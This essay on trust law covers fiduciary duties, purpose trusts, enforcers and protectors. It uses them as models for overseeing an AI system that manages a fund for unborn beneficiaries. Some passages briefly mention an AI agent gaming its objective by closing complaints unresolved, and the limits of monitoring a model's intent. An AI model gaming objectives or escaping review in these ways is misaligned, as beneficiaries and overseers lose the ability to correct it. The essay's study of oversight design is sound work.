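# Purpose trusts, protectors and multigenerational trusts as models for AI stewards of future interests

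## What a trust is, and what an AI steward would be

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds and manages property for the benefit of someone else. English judges developed it from late medieval land law, and families, charities, pension schemes and investment funds now use it across the common-law world. Much of trust law deals with the problem of keeping the manager loyal for decades, often after the person who gave the instructions has died and before some of the intended beneficiaries exist. Anyone who put an AI system in charge of money for later generations would face the same problem. Estate lawyers already discuss similar arrangements. Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, describes an AI program that a founder trains on emails, journals and answers to hypothetical cases, so that after the founder's death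 the program can guide a trust much as the founder would have done.

### The parts of a trust

The settlor (the founder) creates the trust, supplies its property and sets its terms. The trustee, who may be a person or a company, holds and manages the property and must use it as the terms require. The trustee holds it for the beneficiary, who can ask a court to enforce the trust. Suppose a woman transfers shares worth $1 million to a bank, which must pay the dividends to her brother for his lifetime and then give the shares to his children. The bank is registered as the owner of the shares and can vote them, or sell them and buy others. It can take its agreed fee but cannot otherwise use the trust property for its own benefit.

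Lawyers describe the result as divided ownership. The bank has legal title, which carries the power to manage the property, while the brother and his children have equitable title, which carries the benefit. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons 2018) traces the division to two obstacles facing English landowners. Until 1540 they could not leave land by will, and feudal lords collected payments when it passed to an heir. Owners avoided both obstacles by transferring land to someone who promised to hold it for another's use. Some of these holders then kept the land for themselves. The common-law courts treated the holder as absolute owner and offered no remedy, so the courts of equity, a separate set of courts, ordered the holder to keep the promise.

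To create a trust, according to Simmons, a settlor needs an intention to create one, some property, and beneficiaries whom a court can identify. A purpose trust exists to carry out a purpose rather than to benefit identifiable people, so someone other than a beneficiary must enforce it. Scholars still disagree about whether a trust is divided property, a contract for a third party's benefit, or an artificial person resembling a corporation. Whichever view is right, the settlor of a private trust usually has no further role once it exists, and cannot sue a trustee who ignores its terms unless those terms reserve the power to do so.

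Trusteeship is also an office that outlasts whoever fills it. As Sitkoff (2004) explains in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, the trust therefore continues when one trustee replaces another, the new trustee takes over the old one's valid deals, and a bankrupt trustee's personal creditors cannot touch the trust property. A trust could hardly serve several generations without that continuity.

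### What a trustee owes, and what a court can do

A settlor cannot write instructions for every event in eighty years, so modern trustees have wide discretion. Fiduciary duty, the legal duty to use a power loyally for someone else or for a set purpose, limits that discretion.

A trustee's first duty is loyalty. The Utah Code's *Duty of loyalty* (2019), which is typical of American statutes, requires a trustee to administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If the bank sold the trust's shares to itself, an affected beneficiary could generally have the sale set aside, unless the trust's terms or a court had authorised it.

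The duty of care concerns competence. Brown explains in *AI and trusteeship* that English law requires trustees to show the care and skill that are reasonable in the circumstances, and holds professionals to a higher standard than amateurs. Courts look at the quality of the trustee's judgement, so a prudent trustee whose investments fall in a crash has not breached the duty.

The duty of impartiality applies when beneficiaries want different things, as they nearly always do when they belong to different generations. The brother in the example wants high dividends now, while his children would prefer growth. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the duty forbids a trustee to favour some beneficiaries out of self-interest or favouritism, but does not require equal treatment. Even a proportional division can be unfair, as in *Lloyds Bank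 v Duker* (1987), which Brown recounts. The estate held 999 of the 1,000 shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay, worth some £3 million. One heir had a right to 46/80ths of the shares and asked for them. A majority holding is worth more per share because it carries control, so handing over the shares would have left the other beneficiaries with less than their 34/80ths of the value. The trustees had to sell the shares on the open market instead.

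Trustees must also keep accurate accounts and produce them on request, so a beneficiary can find out what the trustee did with the money. However, English courts have long allowed trustees to withhold their reasons for a discretionary decision.

A beneficiary who suspects a breach goes to court. The Illinois General Assembly's *Remedies for breach of trust* gives a representative list of what a judge can do:

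- order the trustee to account
- order it to pay money or restore property
- forbid a breach that has not yet happened
- suspend or remove the trustee, or cut its pay
- put a special fiduciary in charge of the property.

Sitkoff notes that after a trustee is removed, beneficiaries can pursue it personally for losses from breaches it committed in office. That right is useful only if the trustee has assets of its own, and in practice a court seldom acts until somebody complains.

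### The agency problem

Economists call the trustee an agent and the people it serves its principals. An "agency problem" is the trouble that follows when a principal can neither observe everything the agent does nor write a contract that covers every case. Sitkoff gives the example of a house sale. An estate agent on a 5 per cent commission could raise the price by $100 with another $10 worth of effort, but would gain only $5 and so doesn't make the effort. The seller cannot tell that the agent held back, because a disappointing price might equally reflect a weak market. Agency costs, a term from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both.

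One answer is fiduciary duty, which Benthall and Shekman describe as a way to leave the agent's powers intact while letting the principal have the agent's conduct reviewed afterwards. The duties are broad because they have to cover whatever the contract left out.

Sitkoff's main contribution is to show that a trust has two agency problems. The beneficiaries need the trustee to look after their interests, and the settlor needs the trustee to respect the original wishes. Sitkoff calls the second the temporal agency problem, since it persists after the settlor has gone. A trustee in doubt cannot ask a dead settlor what to do, as a lawyer or broker could ask a client. The two loyalties may also conflict, for instance when every beneficiary wants to spend money that the settlor ordered the trustee to save. On Sitkoff's reading, American law puts the settlor first, so the trustee does the best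 it can for the beneficiaries within the limits the settlor set. English law does not necessarily give the settlor this priority.

Tritt, in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that the theory assumes a misalignment of interests between trustees and the people they serve, and that it would steer trust law towards maximising wealth when the donor may have cared about something else. That is a fair complaint about a family trust run by a devoted aunt, but agency problems do not depend on bad motives. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that in the economists' own model, competing interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency problem. An agent who wants exactly what the principal wants but has different information can still do something the principal would have refused.

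In an ordinary family trust, the living beneficiaries do most of the monitoring of the trustee. A beneficiary who notices his payments shrinking asks for the accounts and hires a lawyer if the answers are poor. He has good reason to, because he and his children live on what is left after the trustee's fee and the creditors' claims are paid. Sitkoff suggests this may be why the law lets only the beneficiaries of an irrevocable trust sue for breach.

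If the settlor is dead and the beneficiaries are unborn, the people with the strongest motive to complain do not yet exist, and the person who wrote the terms can neither explain them nor object. Nobody trades interests in such a trust, so there is also no share price to signal trouble. Charities have long had a milder version of this problem. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* attributes failures of nonprofit oversight to the combination of nearly insurmountable agency costs and strict rules on standing, the right to bring a complaint before a court.

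### Three roles for an AI

An AI steward is an AI system that exercises continuing powers over resources for people or purposes that cannot instruct it. A chatbot that answers one question about bonds is not a steward because it has no continuing powers. A shopping assistant is also not a steward, because its user can correct it later.

Discussions of "AI trustees" often confuse three different jobs. In the advisory role, the AI makes recommendations and a human trustee decides. Brown would confine AI to what he calls operational work, such as record-keeping, monitoring and analysis, and leave all discretionary decisions to the human. In the deciding role, a human or a company holds the office of trustee but the AI makes the decisions. Murphy describes one way to do this, in which a limited liability company serves as trustee and its operating agreement obliges its human manager to follow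 the AI's directions. In the office-holding role, the AI itself would be the trustee, with legal title to the property and duties of its own, which Murphy thinks current law does not permit.

| Role | Who makes the choice | Who answers to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Human trustee | Human trustee |
| Deciding | AI | Human or company trustee |
| Office-holding | AI | AI, if the law allowed it |

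These boundaries can shift without anyone amending a document. Family Wealth Report, a trade publication, warns that when an AI adjusts a portfolio too quickly for genuine human review, the human in the loop becomes a "legal fiction". If nobody has time to reject an AI adviser's advice, the AI is making the decisions. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) describes a similar but later shift, cautioning that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own can disappear quickly in practice. The trust deed is therefore a poor guide to an AI's role. One has to look at how often the human disagrees with the AI and what happens when they do.

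*Trusts as Entities Under Restatement (third)* describes a hypothetical computer-trustee that would virtually eliminate agency costs, since a program has no personal debts and no relatives to favor. But theft and idleness are only part of the agency problem, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies three gaps that remain when the agent is software. First, nobody can write the objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Second, the agent acts on information the principal never sees. Third, the principal sees results without the reasoning that produced them. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for human managers, does not close these gaps when the agent is software.

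*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) suggests that inspecting a model's internal states would probably not be enough for an overseer, because it does not guarantee a reliable reading of the model's intent and monitoring takes considerable resources.

An AI steward would also involve a party that family trusts lack, the AI's developer. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, stresses that developers keep control of an AI system after people have come to rely on it, and can revise its behaviour, its memory and the thresholds at which it intervenes. Lange is writing about assistants with living users, and argues that fiduciary duties should fall on whoever exercises that control. A software update to an AI steward could change how a trust invests even though the trustee and the terms had stayed the same.

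### The coastal fund

In a hypothetical case, a founder sets aside $100 million in 2026 to keep a low-lying city habitable for people born after 2100. An AI system chooses the investments and grants. It decides how much to hold in shares and bonds, and whether to spend this year's money on a pumping station, a restored wetland, a stretch of sea wall or nothing. A trust company could hold legal title and sign the contracts, while the AI made the decisions.

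The first beneficiary is born in 2101, 75 years after the fund begins. If the fund made no grants and earned 3 per cent a year above inflation, it would hold about $918 million in today's money by then. At 2 per cent it would hold about $442 million. Careless choices or padded fees that lowered the return by one percentage point a year would therefore cost the beneficiaries more than half of the fund, and the shortfall in any single year would be hard to tell from ordinary market movement. Meanwhile, residents in 2045 want protection for themselves, and builders want contracts. The beneficiaries' interests also conflict with one another, because a wall built for people born in 2101 uses up money that people born in 2180 may need.

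Four questions bring out what any legal device would do for such a fund.

1. Who can complain? A right to sue is of little use to someone who cannot see the accounts, cannot follow the AI's reasoning or cannot pay a lawyer.
2. Who can replace the steward? With an AI this might mean dismissing the trust company, switching to another model or reversing an update. Whoever can do it at will can also choose a steward that reads the purpose differently.
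3. Who can change the purpose? If change is easy, the residents of 2045 may spend the fund on themselves. If it is impossible, the AI may go on paying to defend streets that everyone has left.
4. When does it all end? The founder might choose a date, an event such as the loss of the city, or the day the money runs out, and must also settle who receives anything that remains.

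## Trusts for purposes, and the enforcers who stand in for beneficiaries

Under the beneficiary principle, an old rule of English law, a private trust is void unless some person can enforce it. This is an obstacle for a founder who wants money spent on a purpose, with no particular people entitled to it, because a purpose cannot bring a lawsuit. Several jurisdictions now let the founder appoint an enforcer, who holds the trustee to the purpose, in court if necessary. The coastal fund would depend heavily on an enforcer because it would have no living beneficiary to complain.

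### The beneficiary principle

Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, trace the principle to *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, decided in 1804 and upheld on appeal the next year. A woman had left property to the Bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality". Those purposes were broader than the legal meaning of charity, so no public officer could supervise the Bishop, and no individual had a claim to any of the property. Sir William Grant, the first judge to hear the case, required "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". Because there was nobody, the property went to the next of kin.

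The reasoning runs in four steps:

1. A trust puts the trustee under a duty. Someone who may do as he likes with property has simply received a gift.
2. The duty is real only if a court can enforce it, and a court acts when someone with a right complains.
3. Only a person can hold such a right.
4. A trust for a pure purpose gives no person that right, so it creates no duty and fails.

In *Re Astor* (1952), the owners of shares in *The Observer* had put them in trust for purposes that included better understanding between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust invalid, even though its purposes were public-spirited, because no one had the right to make the trustees carry them out, however willing the trustees were. In *Re Endacott* (1960), a man left the residue of his estate to his parish council to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The Court of Appeal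 held that trust invalid too, although the request was modest and the council was a respectable body.

*Re Denley* (1969) relaxed the third step. The trust provided a sports ground for a company's employees, who owned no share of the land but would clearly lose something if the trustees neglected it. The court upheld the trust because identifiable people benefited from it, directly or indirectly. Alec Morris, one of the scholars Brown and Iwobi discuss, accepts that *Denley* is still good law but considers the decision dubious. *Denley* would help the coastal fund very little. People born after 2100 are easy to describe, but they cannot complain in 2040. Today's residents might claim an indirect benefit, but they have the most reason to want the money spent early.

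*Morice* also raised a separate difficulty, which the lawyer Paul Matthews thinks was the main one. A judge has to be able to tell whether the trustee has complied, and "benevolence" is too vague for that. Appointing an enforcer provides someone to complain but doesn't make the purpose any clearer. Carey Olsen's *A guide to non-charitable Purpose Trusts in Jersey* tells founders to define a purpose so clearly that anyone can say whether a proposed payment falls within it. "Keep the city habitable" would fail this test, because people could disagree about whether a city is habitable if its streets flood twice a year or if no insurer will cover its houses. The founder would have to choose some measure, such as the number of homes above a stated flood risk, before an enforcer could hold the trustee to the purpose.

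### Charities, animals and graves

Charities are the main exception. They have no beneficiaries in the private-law sense, but they benefit the public, so the state enforces them, usually through an attorney general. The coastal fund might well qualify as a charity, because the English statute of 1601 on which judges based their definition of charity listed the repair of sea-banks. The attorney general would then be the fund's enforcer, but would also have to oversee every other charity in the jurisdiction. A founder might prefer a purpose trust, whose enforcer would have only this fund to oversee. A purpose trust could also spend money on things outside the legal definition of charity, such as a campaign for stricter building laws.

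English judges also allowed trusts for a few private purposes: caring for particular animals, maintaining graves and monuments, and saying private masses. In 1889 a court upheld an annuity to keep a dead man's horses and hounds for fifty years. American courts called similar arrangements honorary trusts. Gary's *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* explains that the trustee of an honorary trust may carry out the purpose but has no duty to. If the trustee does nothing within a reasonable time, the founder's heirs can ask a court for the property. So the heirs do watch the trustee, but they have no reason to help the trust succeed because they get the money if it fails.

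In *Endacott* one of the judges called these exceptions "troublesome and anomalous", and the courts have added none since. George Bernard Shaw's bequest for a new 40-letter alphabet had failed three years before *Endacott*. But people still want such trusts. In one survey that Brown and Iwobi cite, 53 per cent of the solicitors who replied had been asked to put them in wills.

Lawyers have also given ordinary people a financial motive to do an enforcer's job. Rounds, in *Trusts for pets*, describes a trust that pays a human beneficiary an annuity for as long as he keeps the founder's pet and cares for it properly. The Quistclose trust in English law, named after a 1970 case, is comparable. A lender advances money for one stated use and can reclaim it if the borrower spends it on anything else. The lender watches the spending closely because its own money is at risk.

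### Was the principle only ever about enforcement?

If the beneficiary principle exists only to ensure that someone can enforce the trust, anyone with the right to sue can take the beneficiary's place. David Hayton, a leading English trust scholar, argued in 2001 that Grant's words call for "somebody" and leave the founder free to choose who. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, June 2026) develops this into a general account. It argues that the principle was an enforcement institution, which ensured that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a theory of human flourishing. On this view, the spread of trusts for pets, frozen human remains and other purposes is a systematic response to real limitations in the old rule. Crawford's extreme case is a trust to maintain an AI companion for ever. That AI is not a steward, because it is looked after and manages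 nothing.

Crawford is uneasy about where this has led. As trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards giving founders what they want, it has displaced people with rights and left trustees with more discretion. It also raises a question of distribution, since few people have fortunes to tie up. Crawford would therefore give purpose trusts a different name and legal category, and would subject them to:

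- stricter fiduciary duties
- more outside oversight
- limits on how long they last
- caps on how much property they can absorb.

Ordinary trusts, too, are increasingly run without monitoring by beneficiaries. Crawford (2026), in *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries*, points to the growth of trusts in which proxies act for beneficiaries and of silent trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know and can leave them unaware that there is a trustee to monitor.

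Defenders of the orthodox rule reply that a trust needs beneficiaries for reasons beyond enforcement. Lionel Smith treats benefit to beneficiaries as part of the mandatory core of trust law. Similarly, the Court of Appeal in *Armitage v Nurse* (1998) described an irreducible core of obligations that trustees owe to beneficiaries and that beneficiaries can enforce. Alexandra Braun objects that a purpose trust can hold property that effectively belongs to nobody, because neither the founder's creditors nor the trustee's can reach it, and there are no beneficiaries whose creditors could. Alastair Hudson suspects that much offshore legislation exists to help foreign investors avoid tax. Morris adds that switching to enforcers would undermine centuries of case law.

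The appeal to history is the weakest of these objections. Mark Pawlowski and Jo Summers cite a count of 65 English cases in which courts upheld purpose trusts, 52 of them in the higher courts. Grant's words in *Morice* also fit Crawford's reading well. Braun's objection is harder to answer, because appointing an enforcer does not make ownerless property available to anyone. Crawford's time limits and caps do address it, but they would cause problems for the coastal fund, which could not work under a limit shorter than 75 years.

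Scotland has already reformed its law through the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024, which recognises private purpose trusts and provides for "supervisors" to enforce them. England has not made a similar change. Its Law Commission set the relevant project aside in 2023 for lack of resources and had not objected in principle.

### What an enforcer can see and do

Jersey, a Channel Island with a large trust industry, has allowed enforcers since 1996. The Cayman Islands followed in 1997 with the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, known as STAR. In the United States, most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute whose section 409 covers purpose trusts. In 2019 Oregon also created the stewardship trust, a special form of trust for owning businesses.

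| | Jersey | Cayman STAR | Uniform Trust Code, s 409 | Oregon stewardship trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Terms of the trust; court as a backstop | Terms of the trust, or court | Founder; otherwise court | Terms of the trust; otherwise court |
| What the enforcer may see | Trust accounts, and more if the terms allow | Terms, documents and information on administration | Whatever a beneficiary may see, in Oregon's version | Same, plus an annual report |
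| Right to sue | Yes | Yes, and nobody else has it | Yes | Yes |
| Pay | Only if the terms or the court permit | Indemnity from the fund | No rule | No rule |
| Who may not serve | The trustee | No strict rule | No rule | The trustee and committee members |
| If the office is empty | Trustee must secure a replacement | Trustee must secure a replacement | Court appoints | Court appoints |

Under the *Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984*, an enforcer can ask for documents that form part of the accounts, but the trustee need not reveal its deliberations or its reasons for a decision. The accounts would show that the coastal fund paid $4 million for a wetland, but not that the AI had compared the wetland with a pumping station, or on what assumptions. The terms of a Jersey trust can give the enforcer wider rights, and a court can order more disclosure. Cayman law gives enforcers wider rights by default.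 According to Ogier's *The role of enforcer* (2023), a STAR enforcer can inspect and copy trust documents and is entitled to information about how the trustee runs the trust.

A Jersey enforcer can ask the Royal Court to make orders about the trustee's conduct, accounts or pay, or to remove the trustee. The enforcer must sue within three years of receiving the final accounts or first learning of the breach, whichever comes first. After 21 years nobody can sue, except over fraud or to recover trust property that the trustee has kept or taken. A careless investment made in 2030 could not be challenged after 2051, half a century before the first beneficiary is born, so only an enforcer who notices it in those early decades can act.

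Under Cayman law, only an enforcer can enforce a STAR trust, so any beneficiaries cannot do so unless they are also appointed as enforcers. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) reports a case in which the judge, Kawaley J, had assumed that one group of beneficiaries would be suited to argue the opposing side, but concluded that their status as beneficiaries gave him no proper basis for assuming this. Mondaq's *Muted voices* adds that the trustee and the enforcer had both opposed giving them that role. A court may therefore hear no opposing argument when the trustee and enforcer of a STAR trust agree.

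A Jersey enforcer may not profit from the office unless the trust's terms or the court allow it, so the enforcer may go unpaid if the founder forgets to provide for fees. South Dakota's version of the American rule is more practical because it entitles the enforcer to pay unless the trust's terms rule that out. Enforcers also need protection in case they make a wrong decision. A STAR enforcer has a trustee's right to indemnity and can ask a court for advice before acting. Carey Olsen's *Written in a STAR Trust* (2024) describes an enforcer who asked the court to approve a decision in advance. Although the law had been in force for 27 years, the parties knew of no published judgment on how a court should treat such a request.

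Jersey bars the trustee from serving as enforcer but allows one to be a subsidiary of the other, so a bank acting as trustee could own the company that supervises it. The founder can also keep the power to appoint and dismiss enforcers, which leaves them answerable to the founder while the founder is alive.

### Oregon's committee, and Patagonia

The Oregon form grew out of Organically Grown Company, which began in the 1970s among small farmers near Eugene and became a large distributor of organic produce. Its founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might drop the mission. In 2018 they used a Delaware trust, because Oregon limited purpose trusts to 90 years and let courts remove any property they thought excessive. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left a trust for her dog, a New York court used a similar power to cut it to $2 million, and the rest went to a charitable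 trust.

Gary helped draft the 2019 statute, which offers founders a ready-made structure in Oregon without either restriction. Under it, a trustee holds the shares, a committee of at least three people votes them and so chooses the company's directors, and one or more enforcers protect the purpose. Nobody may fill more than one of these roles, and everyone in them owes fiduciary duties. The committee must report to the trustee and the enforcers at least once a year. At Organically Grown Company, five groups elect the committee: employees, farmers, customers, investors and community allies. The groups want different things from the company, so at least one would probably object if the committee neglected its mission.

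The default rules are flawed, however, because the committee can dismiss the enforcer without giving a reason unless the trust's terms provide otherwise. It must give the enforcers notice and does not automatically choose the replacement, but an enforcer who criticises the committee still risks losing the job. The committee and the enforcers can also amend the purpose or end the trust if they all agree. That may suit a vegetable distributor, whose employees and suppliers can object. In a fund for the unborn, a few living people could dissolve the trust, although a court would direct where the money went if the terms did not. The coastal fund could not use the Oregon form in any case, because the statute covers only business purposes.

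Patagonia, the American outdoor-clothing company, is the best-known business under a purpose trust. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. They gave all the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust, and the other 98 per cent to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. Whoever controls the votes therefore gains nothing personally by pushing the company for more profit, and Holdfast would quickly notice if the dividends stopped.

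The family chooses and oversees the people who lead the trust, and it also guides Holdfast's giving. For now, this is probably a better safeguard than any statute, because the family knows what the founder meant and cares about it. But the arrangement is only four years old and has not yet passed to a generation that never met him. Other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, have adopted purpose trusts for similar reasons.

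### When the enforcer fails

An enforcer may take his fee, file the accounts unread and never ask a question. If a trustee has reason to believe that the enforcer is unwilling or unfit to act, Jersey law requires the trustee to ask the court for a replacement. But a trustee has little to gain from a more active enforcer. Heape (2008), in *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands*, discusses Matthews's objection that nobody can seriously imagine a trustee suing an enforcer for failing to sue that same trustee. Scotland's Act sets no penalty for an idle supervisor. Mondaq's *STAR enforcer* attributes such criticism to a limited understanding of the office, and stresses that the enforcer can hold a trustee to account much as a beneficiary could. The enforcer does have those powers, but critics worry that someone with nothing to lose may never use them.

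A friend of the founder who serves as enforcer knows what he wanted, which is valuable in the first ten years, when the terms are untested and the documents turn out to be unclear. But she may also have recommended the trust company and be friends with its directors. If the AI steward was the founder's favourite idea, she will be slow to conclude that it is doing badly. She is also likely to be about his age, so she may not be able to serve for long after his death.

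On paper, the law covers the death of an enforcer who has no successor. A Jersey trust is void from the start unless its terms provide for filling the vacancy. Heape thinks this is too drastic, since the court can appoint an enforcer anyway, and prefers the Cayman approach, which puts a duty on the trustee and backs it with a penalty. In Oregon the court must name someone, but only once it learns of the vacancy. In each place the trustee is best placed to report the vacancy but also has more freedom while it lasts. A vacancy of a few months does little harm, but one that nobody noticed for ten years would use up almost half of Jersey's 21-year limit.

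Under Jersey law, an enforcer's resignation has no effect if it is meant to facilitate a breach of trust. The rule stops an enforcer from stepping aside to let a theft go ahead, but Carey Olsen points out that it can also prevent an honest enforcer who disagrees with the trustees from resigning.

All these cases raise the same objection, which Morris puts as "who watches the watchmen?" If a trustee needs an enforcer because trustees cannot be relied on, then the enforcer needs one too, and so on. A family trust avoids this regress because its beneficiaries watch over their own money. The enforcer of a purpose trust looks after something that belongs to nobody, and adding more enforcers does not change that.

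Legislators have tried several ways to stop the regress. The first is to make the enforcer a fiduciary, as Scotland, Oregon and usually the Cayman Islands do. This raises the question of whom the enforcer owes the duty to, and Brown and Iwobi find no clear answer in the Scottish Act. Another is to have the enforcer and the trustee watch each other. This can catch incompetence, because a competent trustee will eventually lose patience with an enforcer who loses documents, but it doesn't help when the two have grown comfortable with each other.

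Heape proposes replacing enforcers after a fixed period, as many countries require companies to do with auditors, so that the enforcer and trustee don't become too comfortable with each other. A new enforcer has no past approvals to defend and some reason to look for mistakes in the old files. Rotation fails, though, if the trustee helps choose each replacement.

The last watcher in the chain can also be a public official. In Jersey the Attorney General can apply to the court about any trust, and so can any other person if the court gives permission. Like the other watchers, an attorney general lacks a beneficiary's personal stake in the fund, but the office is permanent and the trustee does not pay for it. A founder can make it unlikely that every watcher fails at once by choosing watchers who have different employers and leave office at different times.

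### An enforcer for the coastal fund

The fund would end in 2047 under the Uniform Trust Code's suggested limit of 21 years. Jersey sets no limit and lets the founder give an enforcer far more power than the statutory minimum, so this example assumes a Jersey trust with a trust company as trustee.

The first enforcer might be a retired flood engineer, appointed for a single term of seven years. A national academy of engineering and a university take turns nominating her successors, a year before each vacancy. The founder's family, the trust company and the AI's developer have no say, and only the court can dismiss her. If the nominating body misses its deadline, the trust company must go to court within 60 days, and its fee stops until it does. On this timetable, the eleventh enforcer would be in office when the first beneficiary is born. At least three enforcers could review a careless decision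 before Jersey's 21-year limit protected it.

The enforcer needs proper pay and a budget for experts. If these together cost $200,000 a year in today's money, and the fund earns 3 per cent above inflation, they would take about $55 million from the $918 million it might otherwise hold by 2101. She would earn that back by preventing a loss of a tenth of a percentage point in the fund's annual return.

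The trust's terms should entitle her to see:

- the accounts, every quarter
- each significant decision by the AI, with the options it rejected and the reasons it recorded
- every change to the model or its instructions, before the change takes effect
- how often the trust company's staff questioned the AI's decisions, and what happened when they did.

The terms must state that the trustee cannot withhold its reasons, since Jersey law would otherwise allow it to. The trust company's contract with the AI's developer must grant the same access, because a right against the trustee is of little use if the developer holds the records. A trust deed cannot settle how far such records reveal an AI system's actual aims, because that is a technical question.

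The enforcer should be able to run test cases on a copy of the AI, hire engineers to check its answers, and have a disputed grant held back for 30 days while a judge considers it. The power to forbid a grant outright belongs to a protector, which is a different office. The enforcer can ask a court to order repayment of losses, remove the trust company or restore an earlier version of the AI. She may not pick investments or rewrite the trust's purpose, since she would then be a second steward with nobody watching her.

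Her findings should be published every year. The Attorney General can take the fund to court, and a resident can ask for permission to do so, but neither is likely to act on a problem that only the enforcer and the trust company know about.

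## Protectors and their power to veto, dismiss and amend

An enforcer can win in court only if the trustee has broken the terms of the trust, and many poor decisions don't break them. If the AI running the coastal fund paid $4 million for a wetland when a pumping station would have protected more homes, the grant could still fall within the fund's purpose, and a judge would have no reason to reverse it. A founder who wants someone to be able to stop such a grant can appoint a protector, a person other than the trustee who holds powers such as vetoing decisions, replacing trustees or amending terms. The trustee still runs the trust from day to day.

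Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. A wealthy family that moved its trust to Bermuda or Jersey usually had to use a local trust company it had never met, so it appointed a friend or adviser to keep a check on the company. The title has no fixed legal meaning, according to *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026), a judgment of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, Jersey and other territories. A trustee takes on a known set of duties by accepting the office, whereas a protector's role depends largely on the trust deed. In 2013 Bermuda's Court of Appeal blurred the titles by treating "watchdog" and "enforcer" as other names for a protector.

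### What protectors can usually do

The 2026 judgment concerned the X Trusts, a group of family trusts worth billions of pounds that moved from England, mainly to Bermuda, around 1990. Their deeds are fairly typical in requiring the trustees to get the protectors' written consent before distributing capital to a family member, or selling or voting the trusts' shares in one particular company. The protectors can also dismiss and replace the trustees in an emergency, and they decide what counts as an emergency. Other deeds let a protector admit or exclude beneficiaries, control what information beneficiaries receive, move the trust to another country's law, or amend its terms.

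A change of governing law can undo every other safeguard in a trust. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, warns that trustees who can change the law of a trust, or transfer its assets to a new trust in a more permissive jurisdiction, can remove the founder's protections without any beneficiary noticing. It is therefore useful for a protector to be able to veto such a move, but a protector who can order one might use that power to escape his own duties.

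Much also depends on clauses about succession and vacancies, which a founder may barely notice. Each protector of the X Trusts can appoint a successor, and the protectors can give up their powers for good. If the office falls vacant, the trustees need nobody's consent until someone fills it. *Rawcliffe v Steele*, an Isle of Man case from the 1990s, shows the opposite risk. Several crucial powers in that trust needed a protector's consent, so the trust could not function without one. The court held that it could appoint a protector itself.

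### Personal and fiduciary powers

A power is personal if its holder may use it more or less as he likes. For example, a landlord's right to refuse a tenant's request to keep a dog is personal, unless the lease or a statute requires him to be reasonable. A fiduciary power carries a duty of loyalty like a trustee's, so a protector who holds one may not profit from it or let another interest conflict with his duty, as Briggs and Richards explain.

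The deed often settles whether a power is fiduciary or personal. If it does not, a court may still find that the power is fiduciary, as Jersey's Royal Court did with one of the trusts in the *Piedmont* case discussed below. Powers tend to be personal when only the holder's own interest is at stake. Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, describe the Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017, a model American statute they helped to draft. The Act makes most people with powers over a trust fiduciaries, but exempts a beneficiary whose power affects only his own share.

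A clause stating that a protector owes no fiduciary duty is not always effective. The deed in the 2013 Bermuda case contained such a clause. The protector, who was also the principal beneficiary, refused to let another beneficiary see the accounts. The court held that, despite the clause, he had to make that decision in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries.

A fiduciary protector also serves the beneficiaries, not the founder, but some protectors misunderstand this. When beneficiaries of two Jersey trusts asked the Royal Court in 2012 to remove a protector, the court traced the quarrel to his view of himself as "the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". He could ensure that the trustees considered those wishes, but he could not insist that they follow them. Mondaq's *Removal of a protector* reports that Guernsey's Royal Court has since confirmed that it can remove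 protectors and has replaced several. Courts can therefore hold a protector to account, but only if someone brings a case.

### Checking a decision or judging its merits

Trust deeds often require a protector's consent without explaining how he should decide. Suppose a trustee proposes to give $2 million to a founder's 21-year-old grandson. Some reasonable trustees would make the gift and others would wait. On the narrow view, the protector only checks that a reasonable and properly informed trustee could make the decision, so he has to consent. On the wide view, he forms his own opinion of the proposal and may refuse because he thinks the grandson is too young.

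The X Trusts dispute began in 2017, when the trustees proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a two-thirds to one-third split. The protectors were inclined to refuse because they thought the division unfair, were unsure whether the trustees could later revoke it, and feared that the company shares would lose value if the two branches did not coordinate their votes. The branch that stood to receive two-thirds argued for the narrow view, and the other branch argued for the wide view.

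Bermuda's Supreme Court chose the narrow view in 2021, and its Court of Appeal agreed in 2023. The deeds gave the trustees the job of managing and distributing the property, and a protector who could reject any proposal on its merits would in effect become the final decision-maker. The judges also expected the wide view to cause duplicated work and deadlock, since the trustees and the protector could reasonably disagree and block each other indefinitely. Under the narrow view, a court can end the disagreement by deciding whether the proposal is lawful. The Supreme Court thought a protector with this narrow role would still be useful, because he could settle some questions of legality without a lawsuit and act as a go-between for the family and its distant trustees.

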